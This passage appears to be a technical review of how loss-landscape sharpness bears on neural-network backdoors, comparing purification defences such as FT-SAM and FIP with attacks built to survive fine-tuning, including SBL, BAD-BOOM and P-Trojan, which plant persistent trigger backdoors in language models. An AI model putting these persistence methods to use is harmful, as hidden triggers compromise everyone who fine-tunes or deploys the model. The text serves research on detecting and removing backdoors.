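The λ in this example is the curvature along the path fine-tuning takes, which can be far below $\lambda_{\max}$. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and zero in all others, and the movement has a component of only 0.02 along the sharp direction. The rise is then ½ × 100 × 0.02² = 0.02, the same as for the flat backdoor. The top eigenvalue therefore gives an upper bound on the rise for a movement of a given length, but the actual rise can be much smaller.

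Fine-tuning on clean data follows the gradient of the clean loss, so it may barely move the weights that matter to the backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examines this in a toy model, small enough to compute the whole Hessian on trusted clean data. About 208 of the most curved directions captured 90% of the energy (squared length) of the gradients from clean examples, but it took 1,605 to capture the same share for backdoored examples. The weight change that planted the backdoor also lay mostly in directions where the trusted-data loss was flat. These results may not hold for larger networks.

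The distance can also be too short. Mingli Zhu and colleagues, who developed FT-SAM in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with a Blend backdoor for 100 passes through 2,500 clean images. The ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The model already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were very small and the weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed.

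In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the poisoning rate of the label-consistent attack. At 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which then barely changed its neurons' activity. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activity much more and removed more of the backdoor. Heavier poisoning made the backdoor easier to remove, apparently because the model fitted its clean data less well.

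### Whether backdoored models sit in sharper minima

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoored model ends up in a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to learn two different kinds of data. They tracked $\lambda_{\max}$ while training one clean model and four backdoored ones on CIFAR-10. The gap opened late and was large after about 100 epochs, when accuracy and ASR had nearly levelled off. The full set of eigenvalues also covered a much wider range for a backdoored model than for the clean one.

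They then measured sharpness before and after purification with the pruning method ANP and with FIP, their own defence, which penalises sharpness during fine-tuning. TrojanNN is an attack whose trigger strongly activates chosen neurons, and Input-Aware generates a different trigger for each image. Each cell gives $\lambda_{\max}$ and then the ASR in percent:

| Attack | No defence | After ANP | After FIP |
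|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 / 100 | 8.42 / 6.87 | 2.79 / 1.86 |
| Blend | 715.5 / 100 | 8.65 / 5.77 | 2.43 / 0.38 |
| TrojanNN | 616.3 / 100 | 9.41 / 5.78 | 2.74 / 2.64 |
| Input-Aware | 564.2 / 100 | 11.34 / 8.73 | 1.19 / 1.17 |

The differences are huge, but the choice of loss makes them hard to interpret. Karim and colleagues measure sharpness on clean and triggered images together, using the *true* labels for both. A model with a working backdoor misclassifies the triggered images, so it isn't at a minimum of the loss whose curvature they report. When a defence makes the model classify those images correctly, the loss falls and its curvature may well fall too. The drop in $\lambda_{\max}$ could therefore be partly a consequence of removing the backdoor rather than the reason the removal worked.

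Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It gives a higher upper limit on curvature for a backdoored model than for a clean one, but the backdoored model's actual curvature need not be higher. The proof also comes close to assuming that the backdoor is sharp, because it assumes that the backdoor depends on a few weights so sensitive that a slight change to them makes the model ignore the trigger.

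Wu and colleagues measured the clean and triggered losses separately, using 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and a poisoning rate of 10%. Most of the backdoored models were in fairly flat regions of the clean loss. The warping attack WaNet was an exception, with a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 176.2.

The sharpness of the triggered loss varied more across attacks. The triggered loss was flatter than the clean loss for TrojanNN and for SIG and LF, two attacks that add the same faint, smooth pattern to every image. It could be very sharp for Input-Aware, WaNet and SSBA, whose changes depend on the image. It was also sharp for BadNets, even though BadNets adds the same patch to every image. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the patch excites one path through the network very strongly. These results don't support a general rule that backdoors are sharp.

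The two studies' findings on purification also conflict. Karim and colleagues say that a move to smoother minima is common to backdoor removal methods, and in their measurements ANP cut $\lambda_{\max}$ by a factor of 50 or more. Wu and colleagues found that both losses became sharper after defences against BadNets and Blend, especially after ANP and Anti-Backdoor Learning.

In a caveat to their own figures, Wu and colleagues say that Hessian sharpness on triggered data "makes no sense" after a successful defence, because the model is no longer at a minimum of the triggered loss. For example, if the slope is 5 and the curvature is 1, moving 0.2 uphill raises the loss by 1.0 because of the slope and by 0.02 because of the curvature. The Hessian measures only curvature, so this point would look flat even though the loss is changing quickly.

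### Sharpness-aware minimisation and FT-SAM

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to have a low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAM approximates it. Each training step has four parts:

1. Calculate the gradient g of the loss on a small batch of images.
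2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Calculate the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

The second gradient is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, and the extra term grows with the curvature. In one dimension, with ρ = 0.1, it adds 10 to the slope in a valley of curvature 100 but only 0.1 in a valley of curvature 1. SAM therefore keeps making large changes to the weights near the bottom of a narrow valley, and training has trouble settling there. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step instead of one.

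FT-SAM runs SAM on the defender's clean images but limits $\|T^{-1}\epsilon\|_2$ instead of $\|\epsilon\|_2$, where T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Large weights can then move further than small ones.

Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM with 5% of the training data as clean images, against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives average clean accuracy and then average ASR, in percent:

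| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.24 / 95.71 | 56.35 / 89.64 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.83 / 38.81 | 55.75 / 41.76 |
| I-BAU | 88.19 / 5.73 | 52.42 / 60.54 |
| FT-SAM | 92.10 / 2.47 | 52.18 / 1.16 |

FT-SAM raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 because two heavily poisoned clean-label models started at only about 84.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by about four points. With 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, every attack's ASR was at most 5% after FT-SAM, while plain fine-tuning left Blend at 87.98%. FT-SAM did less well in later tests by Xu and colleagues, where around a fifth to a quarter of the ASR survived for Adap-Blend and Narcissus.

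FT-SAM fine-tunes a model with SAM, a method designed to find flat minima, but Zhu and colleagues attribute its success to smaller weights. They found that the neurons that respond most to the trigger tend to have large weights, which may let the trigger override the normal features. SAM shrinks the weights of all neurons, especially the largest weights, while plain fine-tuning leaves them nearly unchanged. On this account, flatness is a by-product. An experiment that shrank large weights without seeking flatness would help separate the two explanations.

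SAM can also have the opposite effect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, ran it on the *poisoned* training set, so that it flattened the mixed loss. This made the neurons that responded most to the trigger respond even more strongly. A stronger backdoor makes poisoned images easier to find, so they used SAM to filter datasets. Filters built on SAM-trained networks caught 34.38 percentage points more of the poisoned images on average.

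If sharpness of the triggered loss decided what fine-tuning removes, the backdoors that BackdoorBench found to be sharp should be the ones that plain fine-tuning erases. The FT-SAM experiments followed BackdoorBench's attack settings, with the same dataset, type of network and poisoning rate, so a rough comparison is possible:

| Attack | Triggered loss, according to Wu and colleagues | ASR before (%) | After plain fine-tuning (%) | After FT-SAM (%) |
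|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Sharp | 93.79 | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| WaNet | Sharp | 98.90 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| Input-Aware | Sharp | 98.35 | 65.85 | 1.07 |
| SSBA | Sharp | 97.07 | 90.04 | 2.80 |
| SIG | Flat | 97.87 | 5.74 | 0.80 |
| TrojanNN | Flat | 99.99 | 35.50 | 4.12 |
| LF | Flat | 99.06 | 93.89 | 3.81 |

There is no clear relationship between a backdoor's sharpness and whether plain fine-tuning removes it. Fine-tuning erased two of the sharp backdoors and left two largely in place, and its results on the flat ones ranged from nearly complete removal to almost none. This is weak evidence because the two teams may have trained separate models, but it fits the point that how far the weights move, and in what direction, matters as well as the curvature.

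### Fisher-information purification

FIP penalises sharpness directly. Calculating the Hessian H at every step would take too much computation, so Karim and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix F instead. F is the average of $gg^\top$ over clean images, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the weights. Its trace is therefore the average squared length of $g$, which measures how strongly the model's predictions change when the weights change. At a minimum of the loss, H has no negative eigenvalues, so $\lambda_{\max}$ can't exceed the trace of H, which the trace of F approximates.

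With L the loss on the defender's clean images and $\bar\theta$ the weights of the suspect model, FIP solves

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2.$$

The middle term favours flatness. The last term protects clean accuracy by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for clean images, as measured by the Fisher matrix of the original model.

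The standard version is also fast because it splits each layer's weight matrix into directions and a strength for each one (the singular values), then trains only the strengths. For one typical convolutional layer, this leaves 256 numbers to train instead of 819,200. Purification took 20.8 seconds on CIFAR-10, roughly a fifth of the time FT-SAM took.

With 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered the ASR of 14 attacks by an average of 95.86 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.28. FT-SAM lowered them by 94.29 and 4.53 in the same tests, so FIP's main advantage is that it preserves more accuracy. On ImageNet, FIP lowered the ASR by 95.44 points and accuracy by 2.40.

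The flatness term, which explicitly penalises sharpness, contributed surprisingly little. Without it, Karim and colleagues' method still cut the average ASR over eight CIFAR-10 attacks from about 100% to 4.6%, compared with 1.5% for the full method.

Their backdoors also seem unusually easy to remove. Plain fine-tuning reduced Blend's success rate to 4.81% in their tests, but Zhu and colleagues found that it stayed at 87.98% after fine-tuning with the same number of clean images and the same poisoning rate. FIP's results may depend as much on how the backdoored models were trained as on flatness.

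Karim and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker penalises sharpness while training a BadNets model. As the penalty increased, the flatter models kept more of the backdoor after FIP, but the initial attack was weaker. The ASR after FIP rose from 1.86% to 6.95%, while the initial ASR fell from 100% to 76.04%. Other supply-chain attacks search for a flat region in ways designed to keep the backdoor strong.

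### Why the numbers can mislead

Rescaling a model's weights can change its sharpness without changing what it computes. For example, suppose a model with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by ab, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². Any pair with ab = 1 gives the same outputs and a loss of zero. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian at such a point is a² + b², which is 2 when both weights are 1 but about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1.

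The same thing can happen in a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so a supply-chain attacker could make a backdoor look sharper or flatter without altering its behaviour. But rescaling also changes the gradients, and therefore the path that fine-tuning takes.

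In the two-weight example, measuring *relative* changes in the weights avoids the problem because the top eigenvalue becomes 2 for every pair. The matrix T in FT-SAM has this effect. But Zhu and colleagues base their explanation on the size of a neuron's weights, which also changes under rescaling.

Raw values of $\lambda_{\max}$ are therefore hard to compare between networks. For the triggered loss of an image-and-text model, *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports 160,000 after an attack that seeks flatness and 327,000 after an earlier version of the attack. Both are hundreds of times larger than the values for the CIFAR-10 models, which Karim and colleagues call sharp. The ratio between two values from the same network is more useful. Here, the quadratic rule implies that the flatter backdoor could tolerate a movement about 1.4 times as long.

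A network can also be flat in most directions and very sharp in a few. For the BadNets model of Karim and colleagues, the trace of the Hessian was 6,625.8, so the average curvature over 11 million directions was about 0.0006. The curvature in the worst direction was 573.8, almost a million times as high. By the quadratic rule, moving 0.2 in the worst direction would raise the loss by about 11.5, while moving as far in a random direction would typically raise it by about 0.00001. Liu and colleagues suggest that defenders add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, but the noise may have to be very large to disturb a backdoor that is sharp in only a few directions.

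Large language models show the same contrast. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that performance stays nearly constant under random changes to the weights within a wide region, called a basin, and collapses outside it. Larger models tolerate larger random changes. The 2025 version of the paper reports that performance fell abruptly when the weights were moved the same distance in the most damaging direction the researchers could find.

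Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning that stays inside the basin should preserve a model's earlier abilities, while adversarial fine-tuning moves in nearly the worst direction and quickly destroys them. Their argument is about normal capabilities. If it also holds for backdoors, clean fine-tuning could leave a backdoor intact even though there is a short route out of its region. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that route from the triggered loss.

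### Edge-case attacks

Federated learning provides the clearest example of a clean loss that is flat because the data never activate the backdoor. In this method, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client trains on its own examples and sends the resulting weight changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious client can send changes that plant a backdoor.

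*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors for this setting. The attacker chooses inputs that look easy to classify but are very unlikely to appear in anyone else's data, and trains the model to misclassify them. Inputs of this kind then trigger the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to add a patch.

*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with phishing emails. One feature of the sender's reputation is zero in most of the data. The attacker sets it to 0.2, a value rare in phishing emails, and labels the altered emails as harmless.

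If honest clients had such emails with correct labels, the backdoor would raise their loss, and their updates would counteract it. Otherwise, their loss stays almost the same as the backdoor grows. Wang and colleagues checked this by varying the probability that the attacker's inputs also occurred in honest clients' data. The honest clients' clean loss was flatter along the attacker's direction at 0% than at 15% or 30%. The triggered loss could be sharp or flat in the same direction.

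Wang and colleagues define a flat region as one where the gradient stays below some small value γ. Flatness helps the attacker because the flatter the honest clients' loss, the smaller the change needed to outweigh their updates. If 19 honest clients and one malicious client have equal amounts of data, the malicious client can decide which way a weight moves by sending a change larger than 19γ.

The attacker can also replace most of its update with values from an honest client. In one malicious update to a ResNet-18, only 747 of about 11.7 million entries were larger than 0.01. Wang and colleagues kept the 1,000 largest entries and copied the rest from an honest client's update. The modified update then had a cosine similarity of 0.983 with the honest one, where 1 means the same direction, and the attack's progress slowed by only 3.85%.

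A defender purifying a trained model has a similar problem. FT-SAM and FIP can flatten only the loss on the defender's clean images, and that loss may already be flat in the directions that affect the backdoor.

Federated learning offers another option, because the server can compare clients. For each weight, the defence by Wang and colleagues counts how many clients' updates move it in the same direction. If too few agree, it leaves the weight unchanged. Otherwise, it discards the most extreme values and averages the rest. Agreement depends only on direction, so small honest gradients still count. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the clients malicious, the defence cut the ASR of an edge-case attack from 71.7% to 0.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 67.9% to 67.7%. On a Twitter sentiment task, it cut the ASR only from 44.0% to 29.6%, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.7%. Wang and colleagues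 suspect that honest clients have less in common in that task, because a tweet's sentiment depends on the whole sentence and not on a few shared features.

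## Attacks that place the backdoor in a flat region

A supply-chain attacker chooses the weights from which the victim starts fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues warned in 2018 that some starting weights might preserve the backdoor. Karim and colleagues looked for such weights by penalising sharpness, but the flattest models lost about a quarter of their initial attack success rate (ASR). Another attack from 2024 avoids that loss by simulating the victim's fine-tuning before releasing the model.

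### Rehearsing the victim's fine-tuning

A network that learns one task and then another often loses the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning on clean data relies on this effect to remove a backdoor. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) uses methods from continual learning, the field that tries to prevent such forgetting. Its attack, Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL), treats the backdoor as the first task and the victim's fine-tuning as the second.

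In the first stage, the attacker trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned images with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. In the second, the attacker continues in small steps on clean images held back from the first stage. With $D_1$ as these images and $\theta_0$ as the weights after the first stage, the second stage solves

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta;D_1)+R(\theta_0,\theta).$$

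R is a penalty on forgetting. One version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), is

$$R(\theta_0,\theta)=\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2,$$

where the Fisher information $F_j$ measures how much weight j matters for the first task. The defence FIP uses the same kind of penalty to protect clean accuracy. In SBL, the first task includes triggered images, so EWC also protects the weights that the backdoor needs. Another version, A-GEM, keeps some first-stage examples and removes from each update any part that would raise the loss on them.

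Pham and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects the backdoor by testing models along the straight line in weight space from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned one. With an ordinary BadNets backdoor, clean loss and accuracy barely changed along the line, while the triggered loss rose and the ASR fell to nearly zero. With SBL, the triggered loss stayed low and the ASR stayed high along the whole line. They conclude that the SBL model is trapped in a region where the backdoor works.

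But position on this line only shows what fraction of the total movement has been covered, so it doesn't show how far the weights moved. If fine-tuning moved the SBL model only a tenth as far as the ordinary one, its triggered loss would rise by about a hundredth as much even with the same curvature. The SBL model may well have moved less, because its gradients were much smaller early in fine-tuning.

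Their theoretical argument has the same two ingredients. With $\theta_B$ as the released weights, $\theta_F$ as the weights after the victim's fine-tuning and $L_0$ as the loss on the first-stage mixture, they argue that

$$L_0(\theta_F)-L_0(\theta_B)\le\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\theta_F-\theta_B\|^2,$$

and that both the curvature and the distance are small. They infer the low curvature from the use of SAM and don't measure it. The inequality also assumes that the slope of $L_0$ is zero at $\theta_B$, but the second stage minimises a different loss, so the slope there need not be zero.

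### How much of the backdoor survived

For the main tests, Pham and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks and dirty-label poisoning of 10% of the training data. The defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives the ASR after each defence, in percent, first for ordinary backdoor training and then for SBL with EWC:

| Dataset and trigger | Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
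|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1.79 → 100 | 1.21 → 100 | 2.50 → 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 8.48 → 100 | 22.29 → 99.98 | 33.13 → 100 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 3.09 → 100 | 1.03 → 100 | 0.20 → 100 |
| GTSRB, Blend | 1.86 → 100 | 0.15 → 100 | 7.12 → 100 |
| ImageNet-10, BadNets | 10.47 → 76.54 | 5.23 → 74.03 | 6.79 → 86.28 |
| ImageNet-10, Blend | 6.88 → 74.06 | 12.65 → 73.42 | 1.41 → 46.79 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, these defences failed almost completely. The SBL models kept good clean accuracy, about 91.5% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, so their accuracy would give the victim no reason to suspect a problem. Lowering the poisoning rate to 1% made almost no difference for BadNets, and neither did fine-tuning for up to 200 epochs.

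The backdoor survived less well on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The comparison there is also less fair, because the defences badly damaged the ordinary models. FT-SAM reduced the ordinary BadNets model's accuracy from 89.65% to 37.08%, which a defender would not accept as a successful repair, but reduced the SBL model's accuracy only from 89.15% to 83.62%. This difference shows that SBL made the model's normal behaviour harder to disturb, as well as its backdoor.

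All of these defences fine-tune the model. Pham and colleagues also tried a simple pruning test on the last layers of BadNets models, and backdoors trained with SBL generally resisted pruning better than those from ordinary training. They did not test trigger inversion, dataset filtering or methods that detect a backdoored model. They also did not test ANP, CLP, I-BAU or FST, several of which work very well on simple triggers.

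Pham and colleagues expect each underlying attack to perform as well against other defences with SBL as without it. BadNets would then remain vulnerable to Neural Cleanse, which can find its small patch, because SBL does nothing to hide the patch. FST would be a particularly informative test because it forces the features to shift, while SBL simulates only gentle fine-tuning.

### Whether flatness does the work

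Pham and colleagues removed parts of SBL to see which ones mattered. The table shows the ASR of BadNets on CIFAR-10, in percent, after four defences:

| How the attacker trained the model | Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.08 | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| SAM only | 28.60 | 3.14 | 0.72 | 99.99 |
| Clean second stage, no penalty | 93.71 | 23.19 | 42.22 | 2.84 |
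| Clean second stage with EWC | 96.31 | 40.52 | 80.00 | 6.13 |
| SAM and clean second stage, no penalty | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SAM and clean second stage with EWC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary fine-tuning at the higher learning rate cut the ASR to 3.14%, which suggests that SAM alone had not produced a region wide enough to hold the backdoor. FT-SAM left the same model's ASR at 99.99%, and the size of the weights may explain this better than flatness does. Zhu and colleagues think FT-SAM works mainly by shrinking large weights. If so, an attacker's earlier training with SAM may have left few large weights to shrink.

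Without SAM, the second stage has the opposite pattern, giving the backdoor some protection against ordinary fine-tuning and almost none against FT-SAM. EWC increases the protection, but at the lower learning rate most of the effect is present without it. Once the attacker also uses SAM, EWC adds no measurable protection because the ASR is already 100%.

EWC does matter when the learning rate in the second stage is high. At the highest rate, running that stage without the EWC penalty erased the backdoor, leaving an ASR of 7.07% before the victim did anything. EWC kept the ASR at 82.09%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.22% to 85.32%.

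Flatness could still explain why the combination works so much better than its parts. Fine-tuning raises the loss on triggered inputs by roughly ½κd², where κ is the curvature along the fine-tuning path and d is the distance moved. If κ is 100 and d is 0.4, the loss rises by 8. Either reducing κ to 25 or halving d lowers the rise to 2, but the model then gives the target class a probability of only about 13%. With both changes, the rise is 0.5 and the probability is about 60%. SAM may reduce the curvature while the second stage shortens the distance, and neither may be enough alone.

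This account fits the ablation and the smaller gradients, but Pham and colleagues did not measure κ or d. SAM could also have strengthened the backdoor directly, since Zhang and colleagues found that SAM on poisoned data makes the neurons that respond most to the trigger respond even more. Separating these explanations would require measuring the triggered loss at equal distances from each model, along the directions in which fine-tuning moved it.

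### Sharpness for a data-only attacker

A data-only attacker cannot choose where the victim's model ends up in the loss landscape, because the victim trains it. The attacker usually optimises the poisoned images on a surrogate, but the victim's training may produce a very different network. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses sharpness to deal with this uncertainty.

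Their method, SAPA, would ideally make the poison work on the worst case among all models that fit the poisoned data well. Finding that worst case is impractical, so SAPA trains a surrogate $\theta^*$ and looks for the worst case nearby. With $D_p$ as the poisoned images and Q as the triggered loss, the attacker solves

$$\min_{D_p}\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ Q(\theta^*+v),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\,D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_p).$$

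The inner maximum in SAPA has the same form as in SAM, but the attacker changes the images. In SBL, the attacker changes the weights and gives them to the victim, so flatness concerns what happens when someone later fine-tunes that model. In SAPA, the perturbation v represents differences between models the victim might train from scratch. A successful SAPA attack is therefore little evidence of whether the resulting backdoor is flat or would survive purification.

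The small neighbourhood also only roughly represents those differences. Two networks trained from different random weights can end up far apart, and the weights of a ResNet don't correspond to those of a VGG network. He and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't explicitly cover changes of architecture, and they rely on experiments to show that the poison transfers.

They added SAPA to Sleeper Agent, the clean-label attack that matches gradients, and poisoned 1% of the training set. The ASR is again measured only on images from a single source class. With pixel changes of at most 16 out of 255, the ASR rose from 90.9% to 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.3% to 72.4% on CIFAR-100, averaged over 50 runs. With changes of at most 8, it rose from 31.5% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.7% to 41.8% on CIFAR-100.

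SAPA still outperformed plain Sleeper Agent when He and colleagues varied the victim's training. Mix-up, which trains on blends of pairs of images, weakened both attacks most, but SAPA still had an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 69.7% for Sleeper Agent. When the victim trained with SAM, SAPA's ASR was 85.3% and Sleeper Agent's was 79.9%. On a vision transformer, SAPA's ASR was 26.3%, only 1.6 points higher than Sleeper Agent's.

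He and colleagues report that SAPA reached an ASR of 94.3% against a VGG11 victim in one experiment and 37.4% in another, although both used the same dataset, poisoning rate and pixel limit. SAPA beat Sleeper Agent in both, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence of how well poison transfers to another architecture.

### Narrow basins in language models

Many backdoors in language models disappear when a user fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain this with the same geometry in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*. They moved the weights of backdoored models in two perpendicular directions and measured the loss on the backdoor task. Ordinary poisoning often put the model in a narrow, sharp basin, so the small weight changes from fine-tuning were enough to move the model out of it.

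Chen and colleagues found wide basins for the ordinary abilities of large language models. Together, the two findings suggest that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor and leave other skills intact by moving the model out of the backdoor's narrow basin while keeping it inside the wide one. Clean fine-tuning would then be a good defence against careless attackers, but not against one who widens the backdoor's basin.

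Zhao and colleagues argue that standard SAM is poor at placing a backdoor in a flat region when the model has a billion weights. SAM allows perturbations of the same size in every direction, but a backdoor may depend on a few very sensitive weights. Their attack, BAD-BOOM, allows larger perturbations to those weights, so training has to keep the backdoor working under larger changes to the weights where it would otherwise break first.

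*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* tested BAD-BOOM on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with one billion. The victims fine-tuned these models on sentiment analysis, mathematics or general instructions, without any triggered examples. The paper reports that the attack kept a consistently high ASR across all three models and tasks, and that performance on clean inputs remained competitive. These models are small, and a larger one might have wider basins for both its backdoor and its normal abilities.

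### Flatness and gradient alignment

A backdoor can also persist because clean training reinforces it. *BadCLIP++* derives a bound that separates this effect from flatness. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of the triggered loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the clean fine-tuning loss. A fine-tuning step moves the weights by $-\eta g_c$, where η is the learning rate. If the curvature of the triggered loss along the step is at most κ, the triggered loss changes by

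$$\Delta L_b\le-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos(g_b,g_c)+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\|g_c\|^2.$$

The first term depends on how the clean-task and backdoor gradients align. If their cosine is positive, a step that improves the clean task also improves the backdoor. Flatness affects the second term. It limits how much a change in the weights damages the backdoor, but it can't make fine-tuning strengthen the backdoor.

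For example, suppose a step has length 0.1 and the gradient of the triggered loss has length 1. Alignment lowers the triggered loss by 0.06 if the cosine is 0.6, and raises it by the same amount if the cosine is −0.6. When κ is 1, the curvature term is at most 0.005, so alignment determines whether the loss rises or falls. When κ is 100, the term can be as large as 0.5, which would outweigh any decrease from alignment. At an exact minimum of the triggered loss, $g_b$ is zero, so alignment has no first-order effect until fine-tuning has moved the model away.

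*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, which relies on gradient alignment and doesn't seek flatness. The attacker chooses a sequence of trigger tokens for which the clean and backdoor gradients are similar, then trains the model on clean and triggered text. To keep the calculation manageable, the attacker compares gradients with respect to the model's final-layer representations, not all of its weights.

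The researchers used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and made the model refuse to answer when the trigger was present. A rare-word trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and clean fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered its ASR from 100% to 70%. The P-Trojan trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. The table includes a better comparison, a trigger optimised only to make the backdoor easy to learn. Each cell gives the ASR before and after clean fine-tuning on SST-2, in percent:

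| Model | Rare words | Optimised for low loss | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100 → 70 | 100 → 91 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46 → 0 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87 → 4 | 100 → 77 | 100 → 100 |

Optimising the trigger therefore doesn't by itself explain why P-Trojan persists. However, Cui and colleagues don't report the gradient similarity of the low-loss trigger or how often an unpoisoned model refuses when the P-Trojan trigger is present. That refusal rate matters because, as in Narcissus, a trigger optimised on a clean model might affect that model without any poisoning.

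The researchers then trained the models on code and mathematics, and P-Trojan still had an ASR of 99% or 100%. But this further training also included clean SST-2 examples, a practice called replay that helps a model keep its earlier skills. Without those examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ASR fell to 67%, and its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.30% to 80.83%.

One would expect that result from alignment, because the clean task reinforces the backdoor only while the user keeps training on that task. Replay may also reactivate a backdoor. The low-loss trigger on the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 4% after the first round of fine-tuning to 17% after the second, which may be a small example of this.

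P-Trojan's backdoor has near-perfect persistence, but the attack has drawbacks. After all the fine-tuning with replay, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.00% in mathematics, compared with 58.91% for a model without a backdoor. A detector based on the model's internal activity caught 99% of triggered inputs, though it wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

BadCLIP++ combines alignment and flatness to attack CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. The attacker optimises the trigger so that triggered pictures have representations close to those of the target class, "banana". Training on clean pictures of bananas should then help preserve the response to the trigger. The attacker also adds a term to align the triggered pictures with their captions, and uses EWC to keep the model close to its original weights. EWC protects what the model knew *before* the attack here,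 which differs from its purpose in SBL.

*BadCLIP++* proves that the gradients of the clean and triggered losses do not oppose each other when the triggered images are close enough to the target class. An update on clean data then does not raise the triggered loss, provided the steps are small enough and the region is sufficiently flat. This guarantee is local, and a defender can break its conditions by taking larger steps or by moving the target class's representations away from the triggered images.

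With 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000, BadCLIP++ had an attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet of 99.99% before any defence and between 96.32% and 99.99% after each of four fine-tuning defences. CleanerCLIP lowered it the most, to 96.32%, though the same defence reduced the ASR of the earlier BadCLIP attack from 98.81% to 1.61%.

Flatness is unlikely to explain most of that gap, because BadCLIP++ is only moderately flatter than BadCLIP. Its trigger and training objective also differ from those of the earlier attacks, and either could have made the backdoor more persistent.

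Another experiment uses linear probing, in which the user freezes the network and trains a new final classifier on its representations. The weights behind those representations don't move, so a wide basin around them can't protect the backdoor from a new classifier that uses the same features differently. BadCLIP++ still had an ASR of 87.43% on ImageNet, but only 47.80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.00% and 8.06% for BadCLIP.

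### Flatness and the forgetting of ordinary skills

The best independent support for the flatness account comes from models without backdoors. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 20 to 150 million parameters, using either SAM or the standard optimiser, AdamW. They then fine-tuned the models on new data and measured forgetting as the increase in loss on the kind of text used in pretraining.

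Models can forget less because they have learned less of the new task, so Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss on the new data. In one setting, they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on computer code, and its loss on the original data rose by about 0.5 after standard training and 0.1 after SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting among models that had started with the same loss on the original data.

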